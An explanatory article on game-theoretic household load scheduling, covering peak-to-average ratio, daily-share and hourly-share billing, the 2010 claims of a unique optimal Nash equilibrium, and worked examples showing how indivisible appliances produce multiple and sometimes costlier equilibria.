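# Multiple Nash equilibria in household load-scheduling games

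## What is a load-scheduling game?

A load-scheduling game is a mathematical model in which electricity users choose when to run their appliances, and each user's bill depends on the others' choices. Power engineers and game theorists use it to study whether households trying to lower their own bills will together spread their demand evenly over the day.

### Why the peak matters

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so engineers size power stations, cables and transformers for the highest demand they expect. Power systems also keep a reserve margin of capacity above that peak (US Energy Information Administration (EIA), *Peak-to-average electricity demand ratio rising in New England*, 2014). When the peak grows relative to the average, some of that capacity runs for fewer hours. New England's peak hourly demand was 52% above its average in 1993 and 78% above it in 2012.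 Much of the equipment therefore stands idle for most of the year, but customers still pay for it (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, *Rethinking Load Growth*, 2025).

Electricity is also more expensive to produce at peak times. Nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants supply a steady base of power at low cost, while plants such as gas turbines meet peak demand at a much higher cost per unit, according to Smets (2014) in *Investigation on Demand Side Management Techniques in the Smart Grid*. In South Africa, peaking plants provide about 1.4% of annual generation but account for roughly 14% of the system's operating costs, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 2026.

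Demand-side management means trying to change how much electricity customers use, or when they use it, instead of adjusting supply to meet demand. A utility can switch customers' appliances remotely, which raises privacy concerns, or it can use prices. Households have so far played a small part. IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) estimates that the world used about 100 GW of demand response (customers cutting or moving their consumption on a signal from the grid or the market) in 2024, only about 30 GW of it in buildings.

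In a load-scheduling game, each household's bill depends on the load that actually results, so an hour stops being cheap once too many households pick it. When cheap and expensive hours are instead announced in advance, every household reacts to the same announcement, and the cheap hours can become congested. Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid*, simulated 30 Texas households whose electric cars moved their charging out of preset peak hours wherever possible. Some off-peak hours became congested, and the average cost was still 13.3% above the minimum achievable, compared with 18.8% without shifting.

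### Measuring flatness

The usual measure of how uneven demand is over a day is the peak-to-average ratio, or PAR. Divide the day into H equal slots, usually 24 hours, and write Lₕ for the total load of all households in slot h. Then

PAR = (highest Lₕ) ÷ (average Lₕ) = H × maxₕ Lₕ ÷ Σₕ Lₕ

If a day has three slots with loads of 6, 2 and 1 kWh, the average load is 3 kWh and the peak is 6 kWh, so the PAR is 2. If households rearrange the same 9 kWh as 4, 3 and 2, the PAR falls to 1.33. At 3, 3 and 3 it reaches 1, the lowest possible value. Households in these models change when they consume electricity but not how much, so the average is fixed and lowering the PAR means lowering the peak.

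Power engineers often quote the inverse, average over peak, called the load factor. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a set of slides from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, gives an average load factor of 53% for US power systems, or a PAR of about 1.9. That figure, like the one for New England, covers a much longer period than the games do, which is a single day, usually the next one.

### Households, appliances and cost

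The standard model comes from Mohsenian-Rad, Wong and colleagues (2010), in *Autonomous Demand Side Management Based on Game-Theoretic Energy Consumption Scheduling*. A group of households shares one source of electricity, and each household has a smart meter that schedules its appliances automatically. The household states how much energy each appliance needs and the first and last time slots in which it may run. For example, an electric car might need to be charged at some point between 11 pm and 8 am.

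A refrigerator (1.32 kWh a day in the 2010 simulations) is a fixed load because it has to stay on and can't be rescheduled. A dishwasher (1.44 kWh) or an electric car (9.9 kWh) is a shiftable load because its owner only needs the job finished in time. A household's strategy is its complete schedule for the day, which can be any schedule that keeps each shiftable load within its permitted window.

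Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues treat loads as divisible, meaning the scheduler can split an appliance's energy among the permitted slots in any amounts within power limits. Many real appliances are indivisible and, once started, run at a set power for a set time. The definitions below hold for both kinds, and the examples use indivisible loads that use 1 kWh per run.

The last part of the game is the cost of supplying a slot, C(L), where L is the total load in that slot. The 2010 model requires C to be increasing and strictly convex, so each extra kilowatt-hour in a slot costs more than the one before. C can represent either the actual cost of generation, which engineers often model as quadratic for thermal plants, or an artificial tariff that the utility designs to steer demand. The 2010 model also lets C differ between day and night. A simpler choice is C(L) = L² cents in every slot. The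 total cost of the day is the sum of C(Lₕ) over all slots.

When cost is convex in load, a flat profile costs less than an uneven one with the same total load. With loads of 6, 2 and 1, the total cost is 36 + 4 + 1 = 41 cents. Moving one kilowatt-hour from the first slot to the third lowers the first slot's cost from 36 to 25 cents and raises the third's from 1 to 4, so the total falls to 33 cents. Further moves bring it to 29 cents at 4, 3 and 2, and to 27 cents at 3, 3 and 3, where no further move helps. If cost were proportional to load, say C(L) = 3L, all of these profiles would cost 27 cents and nobody would gain by shifting load.

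### Two ways to split the bill

The supplier has to recover the total cost from the households, and most papers use one of two billing rules to do this. Let xₙₕ be household n's load in slot h, Eₙ its energy use over the day, and E the total for all households. Assume the supplier takes no profit, so the bills add up to the total cost.

Daily-share billing, the rule in the 2010 model, charges each household a fraction of the day's total cost equal to its fraction of the day's energy:

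bₙ = (Eₙ ÷ E) × Σₕ C(Lₕ)

Hourly-share billing splits the cost of each slot separately, according to who used energy in it:

bₙ = Σₕ (xₙₕ ÷ Lₕ) × C(Lₕ)

*Achieving Optimality and Fairness in Autonomous Demand Response*, by Baharlouei, Hashemi and colleagues, was among the first papers to formulate the hourly rule. *Autonomous Demand Side Management based on Energy Consumption Scheduling*, by Chen, Li and colleagues (2013), studies billing of this kind under the name "instantaneous load billing". With C(L) = L², the hourly rule charges a household Lₕ cents for every kilowatt-hour it uses in slot h, where Lₕ is the total load in that slot.

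Suppose household A runs six 1-kWh loads, all in slot 1, while household B runs two in slot 2 and one in slot 3.

| | Slot 1 (kWh) | Slot 2 (kWh) | Slot 3 (kWh) | Daily-share bill | Hourly-share bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 27.33¢ | 36¢ |
| Household B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 13.67¢ | 5¢ |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 1 | 41¢ | 41¢ |

Under daily shares, household A pays two thirds of the 41 cents because it used two thirds of the energy. Household B pays the rest, even though it avoided the peak. Under hourly shares, A pays for the whole peak because it caused it. Jacquot and colleagues favour the hourly rule because they consider this fairer.

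### A common interest without cooperation

Under daily-share billing, household n pays a fixed fraction Eₙ ÷ E of the total cost, because rescheduling does not change how much energy each household uses. A household can therefore lower its own bill by rescheduling only if it lowers the total cost, which lowers every other household's bill in the same proportion. All households rank all possible schedules in the same order, so this is a common-interest game.

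The example shows how special this is. If household A spreads its six runs as 3, 1 and 2, the total load becomes 3 in every slot and the total cost falls from 41 to 27 cents. Under daily shares, A's bill falls from 27.33 to 18 cents and B's from 13.67 to 9, although B did nothing. Under hourly shares, A's bill falls from 36 to 18 cents, but B's rises from 5 to 9 because A has moved into the less crowded slots that B was using. Both rules give the same bills once the load is flat, since every kilowatt-hour then costs the same.

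The households in a common-interest game are still playing non-cooperatively in the technical sense, although Najy, Crandall and Zeineldin (2013), in *A Critical Assessment of Cost-Based Nash Methods for Demand Scheduling*, call such games "purely cooperative". Saad, Han and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Methods for the Smart Grid*, explain that players in a non-cooperative game may help one another but do not coordinate their choices, so any cooperation has to be supported by each player's own incentives. The households' smart meters exchange information about hourly loads, but each meter calculates only the schedule that minimises its own household's bill and changes only that schedule. If bills can fall only when two households change their schedules at the same time, nothing in the game lets them agree to do it, even if both would benefit.

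### Equilibrium with two households and two slots

The smallest useful example has two households, A and B, each with one 1-kWh load to run in either of two slots. If they choose the same slot, the load in that slot is 2 kWh, the total cost is 4 cents, and each pays 2 cents. If they choose different slots, the total cost is 1 + 1 = 2 cents and each pays 1 cent. The two billing rules give identical bills here. Each cell of the table lists A's bill first and B's second, in cents.

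| | B runs in slot 1 | B runs in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A runs in slot 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A runs in slot 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A household's best response is the schedule that gives it the lowest bill while the others keep theirs unchanged. If B is in slot 1, A's best response is slot 2, and the other way round. A Nash equilibrium is a set of schedules in which every household is already playing a best response, so that none can lower its bill by changing its own schedule alone. In symbols, with xₙ for household n's schedule, x₋ₙ for everyone else's and an asterisk for the equilibrium choice,

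bₙ(xₙ\*, x₋ₙ\*) ≤ bₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ\*) for every household n and every schedule xₙ open to it.

Two cells of the table pass this test: A in slot 1 with B in slot 2, and A in slot 2 with B in slot 1. In either cell, a household that switched would end up in the same slot as the other, and its bill would double.

The usual account of how households reach an equilibrium is best-response dynamics, in which households repeatedly replace their schedules with best responses to the current schedules of the others. Suppose households A and B both begin in slot 1 and take turns. If A goes first, it moves to slot 2, B then cannot improve its schedule, and the process stops. If B goes first, B ends up in slot 2 instead, so the order of moves determines which equilibrium they reach. If both respond at once, they both move to slot 2, find it just as crowded, and move back, and this can continue forever. Mohsenian-Rad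 and colleagues accordingly prove that their procedure converges if no two households update at the same time.

All of this assumes that households care only about the bill, as long as their appliances run within the permitted windows. Najy and colleagues use the same two-by-two game to show how much the equilibria depend on this assumption. They suppose that each household values running its load in slot 1 at 3 units and in slot 2 at 1 unit, on the same scale as the bill. Slot 1 is then the better choice whatever the other household does, so both pick it. This is the only equilibrium, and its PAR is 2, compared with 1 in the original game.

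In the original game, the two equilibria differ only in which household runs first. Both put a load of 1 kWh in each slot and cost 2 cents in total, and no schedule costs less. Neither the supplier nor the households have any reason to prefer one to the other, so having several equilibria is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when some cost more than others. Households can also swap places when loads are divisible, so when Jacquot and colleagues restate the 2010 theorem that the equilibrium is unique, they apply it only to the total load in each slot and not to the individual schedules.

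## Why was the equilibrium thought to be unique and optimal?

The claim that a load-scheduling game has a single equilibrium, which is also the cheapest schedule, comes from two 2010 papers. Mohsenian-Rad, Wong and colleagues presented the first, *Optimal and Autonomous Incentive-based Energy Consumption Scheduling Algorithm for Smart Grid*, at a conference in January and published a longer version as a journal article later that year. According to Najy and colleagues, by 2013 the journal article was by far the most cited work on lowering the peak-to-average ratio (PAR) through demand-side management.

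The claim is nearly right for divisible loads. Every equilibrium minimizes total cost, and the total load in each slot is the same across all equilibria, but individual households' schedules can differ.

### The assumptions and the theorems

Write xₙₐₕ for the energy that appliance a in household n uses in slot h, and Eₙₐ for the energy it needs over the day. In the 2010 model a schedule is valid if it meets three conditions for every appliance:

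- Σₕ xₙₐₕ = Eₙₐ
- xₙₐₕ = 0 in every slot outside the permitted window
- minimum power ≤ xₙₐₕ ≤ maximum power in every slot inside the window

The minimum allows for appliances that draw standby power. Loads are divisible because xₙₐₕ can be any real number between the two limits. The cost function in each slot is increasing and strictly convex, and households pay by the daily-share rule. The supplier may add a profit margin, which raises every bill by the same factor and so does not change which schedule is cheapest.

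From these assumptions Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues derive three main theorems:

1. **Uniqueness.** A Nash equilibrium always exists, and there is only one.
2. **Optimality.** The equilibrium minimises the total cost.
3. **Convergence.** If no two households update at the same time, best-response dynamics lead to the equilibrium from any starting point.

They also argue that no household would gain by misreporting its schedule. If all this holds, a utility can set the tariff and leave the scheduling to the households' meters. The total cost will be as low as if one central computer had scheduled every appliance, and households won't have to disclose which appliances they use.

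### How the algorithm works

Each household's smart meter runs the same procedure:

1. The meter starts with random figures for its own household's hourly loads and for everyone else's.
2. When its turn comes, it finds the valid schedule that minimises the total cost, treating the other households' loads as fixed. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard numerical methods solve quickly.
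3. If the new schedule differs from the old one, the meter adopts it and broadcasts only the household's new total load for each hour.
4. The other meters update their records.
5. The process ends when no meter announces a change.

In a small example of the procedure, household A has 3 kWh of divisible load for slots 1 and 2, household B has 3 kWh for slots 2 and 3, and C(L) = L² cents. Both households start with all their load in slot 2.

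| | A's load in slots 1, 2 (kWh) | B's load in slots 2, 3 (kWh) | Total load in slots 1, 2, 3 (kWh) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 6, 0 | 36¢ |
| A moves | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 18¢ |
| B moves | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 13.5¢ |
| A moves | 2.25, 0.75 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25, 2.25, 1.5 | 12.38¢ |
| B moves | 2.25, 0.75 | 1.125, 1.875 | 2.25, 1.875, 1.875 | 12.09¢ |
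| Limit | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 12¢ |

At each turn, a household levels the load across the two slots it can use. Each move removes three quarters of the remaining excess over 12 cents, so the households approach the flat profile but never reach it. In practice, the meters stop once the changes are negligible.

The proof of convergence uses the fact that, under daily-share billing, a household's best response never raises the total cost. Since the total cost cannot fall below zero, it must eventually settle. The total cost is a potential function for the game, meaning a single function of all schedules that falls whenever one household's change lowers its own bill. Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Demand Response in the Smart Grid*, point out that best-response dynamics are then the same as block coordinate minimisation, a numerical method that minimises a function over one group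 of variables at a time. Tibshirani, in the lecture slides *Coordinate Descent*, notes that the order of the updates is arbitrary but that making them one at a time is critical.

A falling total cost shows that the process settles down, but not that it settles at the minimum. The argument for the minimum relies on the other two theorems.

### Why households do not get stuck above the minimum

Under daily-share billing, the cheapest schedule is always an equilibrium. No change to that schedule can lower the total cost, so no household can lower its bill by changing its own part. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues derive the converse, that every equilibrium is the cheapest schedule, from uniqueness. If there is only one equilibrium, it must be the cheapest schedule, since the cheapest schedule is one.

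Their proof of uniqueness has a gap, however. They observe that each household's payoff (its bill with a minus sign) is strictly concave in its own schedule, and then cite a theorem by Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, that every "strictly concave game" has a unique equilibrium. But the theorem requires more than strict concavity in each player's own choice. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, set out the condition, which Rosen called diagonal strict concavity. Let Pₙ be household n's payoff and ∇ₙPₙ the rate at which it changes with the household's own schedule. There must be positive weights rₙ such that, for any two different sets of schedules x and y,

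Σₙ rₙ (yₙ − xₙ) · (∇ₙPₙ(y) − ∇ₙPₙ(x)) < 0

Under daily-share billing, ∇ₙPₙ depends only on the total load in each slot. If x and y divide the load differently among households but have the same total in each slot, the second bracket is zero for every household. The sum is then zero rather than negative, whatever the weights, so Rosen's theorem does not apply.

The optimality theorem survives because there is another way to prove it. Suppose every household is already playing a best response, and compare its schedule xₙ with any other valid schedule yₙ. With divisible loads the household could move a small part of the way from xₙ to yₙ, because any mixture of two valid schedules is also valid. Such a move does not lower its bill, so it does not lower the total cost either. If the cost function is smooth, the effect of small moves by all households together is the sum of their separate effects,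 so a small joint move does not lower the total cost. And a convex function that does not fall at the start of a straight line cannot fall further along it. With F for the total cost,

F(y) ≥ F(x) + Σₙ ∇ₙF(x) · (yₙ − xₙ) ≥ F(x)

Therefore, no set of schedules y costs less than x. This is a special case of a result in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) for any game with convex strategy sets and a smooth potential that is concave, or convex when players minimise costs.

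The 2010 assumptions do not include smoothness. Tibshirani gives an example of a convex function with a kink where no move along a single axis lowers its value, but a diagonal move does. The same thing can happen with a real type of tariff. Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues illustrate convex costs with the rates of BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, which charges 5.9 cents per kWh up to a threshold and 8.3 cents beyond it. Suppose these rates apply in each slot with a threshold of 2 kWh. If household A from the table uses all 3 kWh in slot 1, and household B uses 2 kWh in slot 2 and 1 kWh in slot 3, the total cost is 37.8 cents.

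If A moves energy to slot 2, it saves at most 8.3 cents per kWh in slot 1 and pays 8.3 cents more in slot 2. If B moves energy from slot 2 to slot 3, it saves 5.9 cents per kWh and pays at least 5.9 cents more. Neither can lower its bill alone, so this is an equilibrium. Yet if each moved 1 kWh at the same time, every slot would carry 2 kWh and the total cost would fall to 35.4 cents. The 2010 theorems do not cover this tariff because it is not strictly convex. The quadratic cost function in the 2010 simulations is smooth and strictly convex, so the problem does not arise there.

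The proof also needs each household's valid schedules to be independent of what the others do. With a shared limit, one household could be unable to change its schedule until another changed its own. *Decentralized Charging Control of Electric Vehicles in Residential Distribution Networks* (2017) imposes shared voltage limits on a group of charging cars, but the 2010 model has no shared limits.

### The total load is unique, but the schedules are not

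Strict convexity guarantees that all equilibria have the same total load in each slot. Suppose one set of schedules had totals of 3 and 1 kWh in two slots and another had 1 and 3 kWh, each costing 10 cents under C(L) = L². If each household ran the average of its two schedules, the totals would be 2 and 2 kWh and the cost 8 cents, so neither original set was the cheapest. The same reasoning rules out any two cheapest sets with different totals. It does not rule out two cheapest sets with the same totals, because averaging them leaves the totals unchanged.

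Two households might each have 2 kWh of divisible load to schedule across two slots. If both put 1 kWh in each slot, the total load is 2 kWh per slot, the total cost is 8 cents, and each household pays 4 cents. If household A instead puts all its load in slot 1 and household B puts all its load in slot 2, the totals and bills are the same. Both arrangements are equilibria because the total load is flat and any change by one household would make it uneven.

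There are infinitely many more equilibria, because A can put any amount a between 0 and 2 kWh in slot 1 and the rest in slot 2, as long as B does the reverse. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026), which studies a different game with a smooth convex potential, uses the 1997 result to show that any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. A household with several appliances can also swap energy between them without changing its hourly load.

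This multiplicity is harmless because total cost and PAR are the same in every equilibrium, and so is each household's bill under daily-share billing.

Even a slight preference about timing singles out one equilibrium. Jacquot and colleagues give each household a preferred schedule and a discomfort cost that grows with the squared distance from it. Suppose A prefers to use both its kilowatt-hours in slot 1, while B prefers to use one in each slot. As the weight on discomfort shrinks towards zero, the only equilibrium approaches 1.5 and 0.5 kWh for A, and 0.5 and 1.5 kWh for B. Without the preferences, this is one of many ways to produce a flat total.

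### The 2010 simulation

Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10 simulated households. Each had 10 to 20 fixed appliances and 10 to 20 shiftable ones, and about half of the total load was shiftable. Eight of the ten had an electric car to charge between the afternoon and the early morning. The cost of a slot was 0.3 × L² cents from 8 am to midnight and 0.2 × L² cents at night.

On a simulated day without scheduling, every appliance started at the beginning of its permitted window and ran at its typical power. The PAR was 2.1 and the total cost was $44.77. With scheduling, the PAR fell to 1.8 and the cost to $37.90, and every household paid less. The algorithm converged after 22 iterations, or about two per household.

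The article gives these improvements as 17% and 18%, but those figures are the reductions divided by the final values. Measured from the starting values, the PAR fell by about 14% and the cost by about 15%. The January conference version had larger gains of about 38% on both measures, with the PAR falling from 2.1 to 1.3 and the cost from $86.47 to $53.81. It used a different set-up, in which the permitted windows were random within the day and a given load cost half as much to supply at night as in the daytime.

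A load with a PAR of 1.8 is still far from flat, but no valid schedule was cheaper under the given cost function. The remaining unevenness came from fixed loads, limited scheduling windows and cheaper night hours. In 50 further scenarios, the cheapest schedules had almost the lowest PAR achievable. When 90% of the load was shiftable, the PAR fell to about 1.35.

The individual households' loads were much less even than the combined load. One household had a PAR of about 4.5, while the combined load had a PAR of about 1.85. The utility needs only the combined load to be flat, and households can achieve that by concentrating their use in different hours.

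### Which loads can be spread in any amounts?

All of these results depend on the assumption that an appliance's energy can be spread over its permitted slots in any amounts. This is reasonable for some electric cars. The car in the 2010 simulation needs 9.9 kWh, and the conference version gives a maximum charging rate of 3.3 kW. It could charge at full power for three hours, at 1.1 kW for all nine hours between 11 pm and 8 am, or at rates that vary between hours. *Decentralized Charging Control of Electric Vehicles in Residential Distribution Networks* likewise assumes that a car can charge at any power from zero to a maximum. The assumption does not hold for a charger that can only switch on and off at a fixed power.

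Cars with variable charging can smooth demand very well. *Optimal Charging of Electric Vehicles in Smart Grid* (2012) proves that the cheapest total load is flat when the limits on charging rates do not bind. When they do bind, the best pattern is "valley-filling", in which cars charge when demand is low and raise it towards a common level as far as the limits allow. Cars can also make up much of the load that households can shift. In the Texas data that Jacquot and colleagues used, cars accounted for 20.4% of the 30 households' energy, and electric heating brought the flexible share to 25.8%.

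By contrast, a washing machine that uses about 1.5 kWh per run, as in the 2010 simulation, could not wash clothes by drawing about 62 watts continuously for 24 hours, yet the model would allow this. Najy and colleagues object that typical household appliances are indivisible, so a household can choose only when to start them. They conclude that this alone is enough to "nullify all the theoretical results" of the 2010 article. That conclusion is too sweeping for loads such as variable car charging, but the objection is serious for washing machines, dishwashers and dryers, which the 2010 simulation treated as divisible.

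The proof of optimality fails for these appliances because it relies on shifting small amounts of load between slots to see whether the bill falls. A washing machine that uses 1.5 kWh in a single slot can run in slot 1 or slot 2, but it cannot move a tenth of its load from one to the other. Averaging the two schedules also fails, because running half a wash in each slot is not a valid schedule.

The conference version briefly acknowledges the issue. It suggests either rounding the scheduled power to levels the appliance can use or restricting the variables to those levels from the start, but calls the matter "beyond the scope of this paper". Rounding can undo the benefit of scheduling. In the earlier example of two households with a 1 kWh load each, if the loads are divisible, one optimal schedule has each household use 0.5 kWh in each of the two slots. If both households rounded to the same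 slot, the total cost would double from 2 to 4 cents.

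## Why do indivisible appliances create many equilibria?

Najy and colleagues objected in 2013 that a household can choose only when to start an appliance, not how much power it draws. *A Distributed Demand-Side Management Framework for the Smart Grid* (Barbato, Capone and colleagues, 2014) models appliances this way, giving each a fixed sequence of power levels and exactly one starting slot. An appliance that runs for d slots within a window of W slots has W − d + 1 possible start times. For example, a two-hour dishwasher cycle that has to fit between 8 pm and 7 am can start at ten different hours. Smets counts 331,776 schedules for one household with four appliances that can each start in any of 24 hours. But the number is finite and there are no intermediate schedules, so a household cannot make the small changes that the proof of optimality relies on.

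Of the three 2010 guarantees, uniqueness and optimality no longer hold for indivisible appliances, but part of the convergence result does. Each change of schedule still lowers the total cost, so the same set of schedules can never recur. Because there are finitely many such sets, households that take turns must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The cheapest schedule is still an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one.

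The optimality claim nevertheless continued to appear in work on indivisible appliances. Barbato and colleagues prove that their game has a potential function, assuming each appliance is small compared with the total load, and then state as a corollary that the equilibrium minimises the total price. The corollary does not follow, because although the lowest point of a potential function is always an equilibrium, there can be other equilibria where the function is higher.

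### A game with two equilibria

Najy and colleagues support their objection with a small counterexample. Household 1 has a fixed load of 1 kWh in slot 1 and a shiftable load of 2 kWh. Household 2 has a fixed load of 5 kWh in slot 2 and a shiftable load of 2.5 kWh. Each shiftable load can run in any one of the three slots. The cost function is C(L) = L² cents. Household 1 uses 3 of the 10.5 kWh, so under daily-share billing it pays two sevenths of the total cost and household 2 pays five sevenths. In the table, (1, 3) means that household 1 runs its shiftable load in slot 1 and household 2 runs its own in slot 3. The equilibria are in bold.

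| Choices | Total load in slots 1, 2, 3 (kWh) | Total cost | Household 1's bill | Household 2's bill | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5.5, 5, 0 | 55.25¢ | 15.79¢ | 39.46¢ | 1.57 |
| (1, 2) | 3, 7.5, 0 | 65.25¢ | 18.64¢ | 46.61¢ | 2.14 |
| **(1, 3)** | **3, 5, 2.5** | **40.25¢** | **11.50¢** | **28.75¢** | **1.43** |
| (2, 1) | 3.5, 7, 0 | 61.25¢ | 17.50¢ | 43.75¢ | 2.00 |
| (2, 2) | 1, 9.5, 0 | 91.25¢ | 26.07¢ | 65.18¢ | 2.71 |
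| (2, 3) | 1, 7, 2.5 | 56.25¢ | 16.07¢ | 40.18¢ | 2.00 |
| **(3, 1)** | **3.5, 5, 2** | **41.25¢** | **11.79¢** | **29.46¢** | **1.43** |
| (3, 2) | 1, 7.5, 2 | 61.25¢ | 17.50¢ | 43.75¢ | 2.14 |
| (3, 3) | 1, 5, 4.5 | 46.25¢ | 13.21¢ | 33.04¢ | 1.43 |

The cheapest schedule is (1, 3), which puts the larger shiftable load in the empty slot 3 and the smaller one in slot 1, on top of the 1 kWh already there. At (3, 1) the two loads are swapped, and the total cost is 1 cent higher. Both households would pay less at (1, 3), but they would both have to move to reach it. If only household 1 moves, to slot 1, the total cost rises from 41.25 to 55.25 cents. If only household 2 moves, to slot 3, it rises to 46.25 cents. Moving either load to slot 2, which already has 5 kWh, raises the total cost even more.

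If loads were divisible, (3, 1) would not be an equilibrium. Household 2 could move 0.75 kWh of its 2.5 kWh from slot 1 to slot 3, which would put 2.75 kWh in each and lower the total cost to 40.125 cents. Moving a small amount helps because slot 1 is fuller than slot 3, but moving all 2.5 kWh would make slot 3 the fuller one.

The bills printed in the paper's table do not match its billing formula. Under the formula, which is the hourly-share rule, household 1 would pay 9 cents and household 2 would pay 31.25 cents at (1, 3). The table instead gives the daily-share bills, which are 11.50 and 28.75 cents. The error does not affect the counterexample, because (1, 3) and (3, 1) are the only equilibria under either rule. Smets finds the same two equilibria when he reworks the game with a steeper tariff, in which the price per kilowatt-hour, rather than the cost of the slot, equals the load squared.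 The worse equilibrium then costs about 5% more than the better one, compared with 2.5% in the original.

In this game, the PAR is the same at both equilibria, although Najy and colleagues say that stopping at (3, 1) leads to a smaller reduction. Household 2's fixed load always keeps slot 2 at 5 kWh, and neither equilibrium puts more than that in another slot. The average load is 3.5 kWh, so the PAR is 1.43 at both. The example shows that households can get stuck with bills that are too high, but a utility worried about its peak would have no reason to prefer one equilibrium over the other.

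### An example with a needlessly high peak

A slightly larger game, without fixed loads, has equilibria with different peaks. Suppose households A and B each have a 5 kWh load, and C and D each have a 3 kWh load. Each load runs in one of two slots, C(L) = L² cents, and households are billed by daily shares. Each household has two choices, so there are 16 schedules, which fall into five kinds.

| Arrangement | Schedules | Loads in the two slots (kWh) | Total cost | PAR | Equilibrium? |
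|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 2 | 16, 0 | 256¢ | 2.00 | No |
| C or D alone, the rest together | 4 | 13, 3 | 178¢ | 1.63 | No |
| A or B alone, the rest together | 4 | 11, 5 | 146¢ | 1.38 | No |
| A with B, C with D | 2 | 10, 6 | 136¢ | 1.25 | Yes |
| A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C | 4 | 8, 8 | 128¢ | 1.00 | Yes |

Six of the 16 schedules are equilibria. Four of them are flat, with the same total load in both slots. In the other two, the large loads share one slot and the small loads share the other, so the peak is 25% higher and every household's bill is about 6% higher than in the flat schedules.

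A short calculation explains why the uneven schedule is stable. Suppose a household moves a load of w kWh from a slot with total load Lᵢ to one with total load Lⱼ. With quadratic costs, the total cost changes by

(Lᵢ − w)² + (Lⱼ + w)² − Lᵢ² − Lⱼ² = 2w × (w − (Lᵢ − Lⱼ))

The move therefore lowers the cost only if the load is smaller than the gap between the two slots. In the uneven schedule the gap is 10 − 6 = 4 kWh. A and B, the households in the fuller slot, each have 5 kWh to move, which is more than the gap. C and D could only move into the fuller slot, which would raise the cost.

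The same rule holds for any other strictly convex cost function, provided both slots have the same function. With quadratic costs, a similar rule holds for an appliance that runs for several slots. The household moves it only if the average load in the slots it would leave exceeds the average in the slots it would enter by more than the appliance's power.

The rule above is also the equilibrium condition in load balancing games from computer science, with machines in place of slots. In these games, jobs of different sizes each choose one of several identical machines, and the cost to a job is the total load on its machine. *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (Mamageishvili and Penna, 2015) states that in equilibrium, no job can reach a lower load by moving, counting its own size in the new machine's load. The paper also uses the sum of squared loads as the potential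 and describes equilibria as its "local optima", meaning allocations that no move of a single job can improve.

### Single moves and trades

If A and C trade slots, the fuller slot, which A shares with B, loses 5 kWh and gains 3. This has the same effect as moving a single 2 kWh load, which is less than the 4 kWh gap, and it leaves 8 kWh in each slot. But a trade requires moves by two different households, and the first move alone widens the gap.

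| | Loads in the two slots (kWh) | Total cost | A's bill | C's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 10, 6 | 136¢ | 42.50¢ | 25.50¢ |
| A moves | 5, 11 | 146¢ | 45.63¢ | 27.38¢ |
| C moves the other way | 8, 8 | 128¢ | 40.00¢ | 24.00¢ |

Household A won't move first, because that would raise the total cost from 136 to 146 cents and increase A's own bill. If C moved first, the total cost would rise to 178 cents. All four households would gain from the completed trade, but they have no way to agree on it in the game.

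The stricter concept of a strong Nash equilibrium rules out such cases, because it requires that no group of players can change their choices together so that every member gains. Under daily-share billing, all households could jointly switch to the cheapest schedule and pay less, so only the cheapest schedules are strong equilibria. This result depends on the households' common interest. *Strong Stability of Nash Equilibria in Load Balancing Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2013) reports that with two machines every ordinary equilibrium is also strong. In that game, each player cares about the load on their own machine. If households cared about the load in their own slot, C in the example would refuse to trade a slot with 6 kWh for one with 8.

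In scheduling theory, a "jump" moves one job to another machine and a "swap" exchanges two jobs. *A k-swap Local Search for Makespan Scheduling* (Rohwedder, Safari and Vredeveld, 2024) studies a generalisation, the k-swap, which exchanges up to k jobs between two machines. Sometimes only these larger exchanges can lower the cost. Suppose two households with 5 kWh each share one slot and four households with 2 kWh each share the other, giving loads of 10 and 8 kWh. No single move lowers the cost, and neither does swapping a 5 kWh load for a 2 kWh load, which would leave 7 and 11 kWh. Flattening the schedule to 9 kWh in each slot requires exchanging one 5 kWh load for two 2 kWh loads, which involves three households.

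Pairwise trades therefore remove some poor schedules but not all. Rohwedder and colleagues cite a guarantee that, in any schedule no jump can improve, the maximum load across m machines is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1) times the smallest achievable maximum, or 4/3 times with two machines. Allowing swaps as well as jumps does not improve that worst-case guarantee.

Some trades need no agreement between households because both loads belong to the same one. If A and C in the four-load example were two appliances in one home, the home's smart meter would schedule them together and reach the flat schedule by itself. If A and B shared one home and C and D another, neither meter could make the trade alone, and the uneven schedule would remain an equilibrium. A game with fewer, larger players can therefore have fewer poor equilibria, and a game in which one player controlled every appliance would have none.

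Trades within a home may add little when the home has only a few appliances to move. Barbato and colleagues simulated groups of 5, 20 and 50 homes with four shiftable appliances each, using data from Italian households. They compared a game in which every appliance schedules itself with one in which each home schedules all its appliances together. The total bills always differed by less than 3%. Their tariff charged for electricity by the hour, so the result does not carry over directly to daily-share billing.

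### Why there are so many equilibria

Much of the multiplicity comes from symmetry. If every slot has the same cost function and there are no fixed loads or restricted windows, relabelling the slots can turn one equilibrium into another with the same cost. In the four-household example, swapping the two slots does this to every equilibrium. With more slots, there are more ways to relabel them. For appliances that run for several hours in a row, shifting everyone's schedule by the same number of hours has the same effect, if a run can continue past midnight. Najy and colleagues cite these shifts as the intuitive reason why the number of poor equilibria grows quickly with the size of the game.

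Swapping identical loads also creates copies of an equilibrium. C and D both have 3 kWh, so if they change places the slot totals stay the same.

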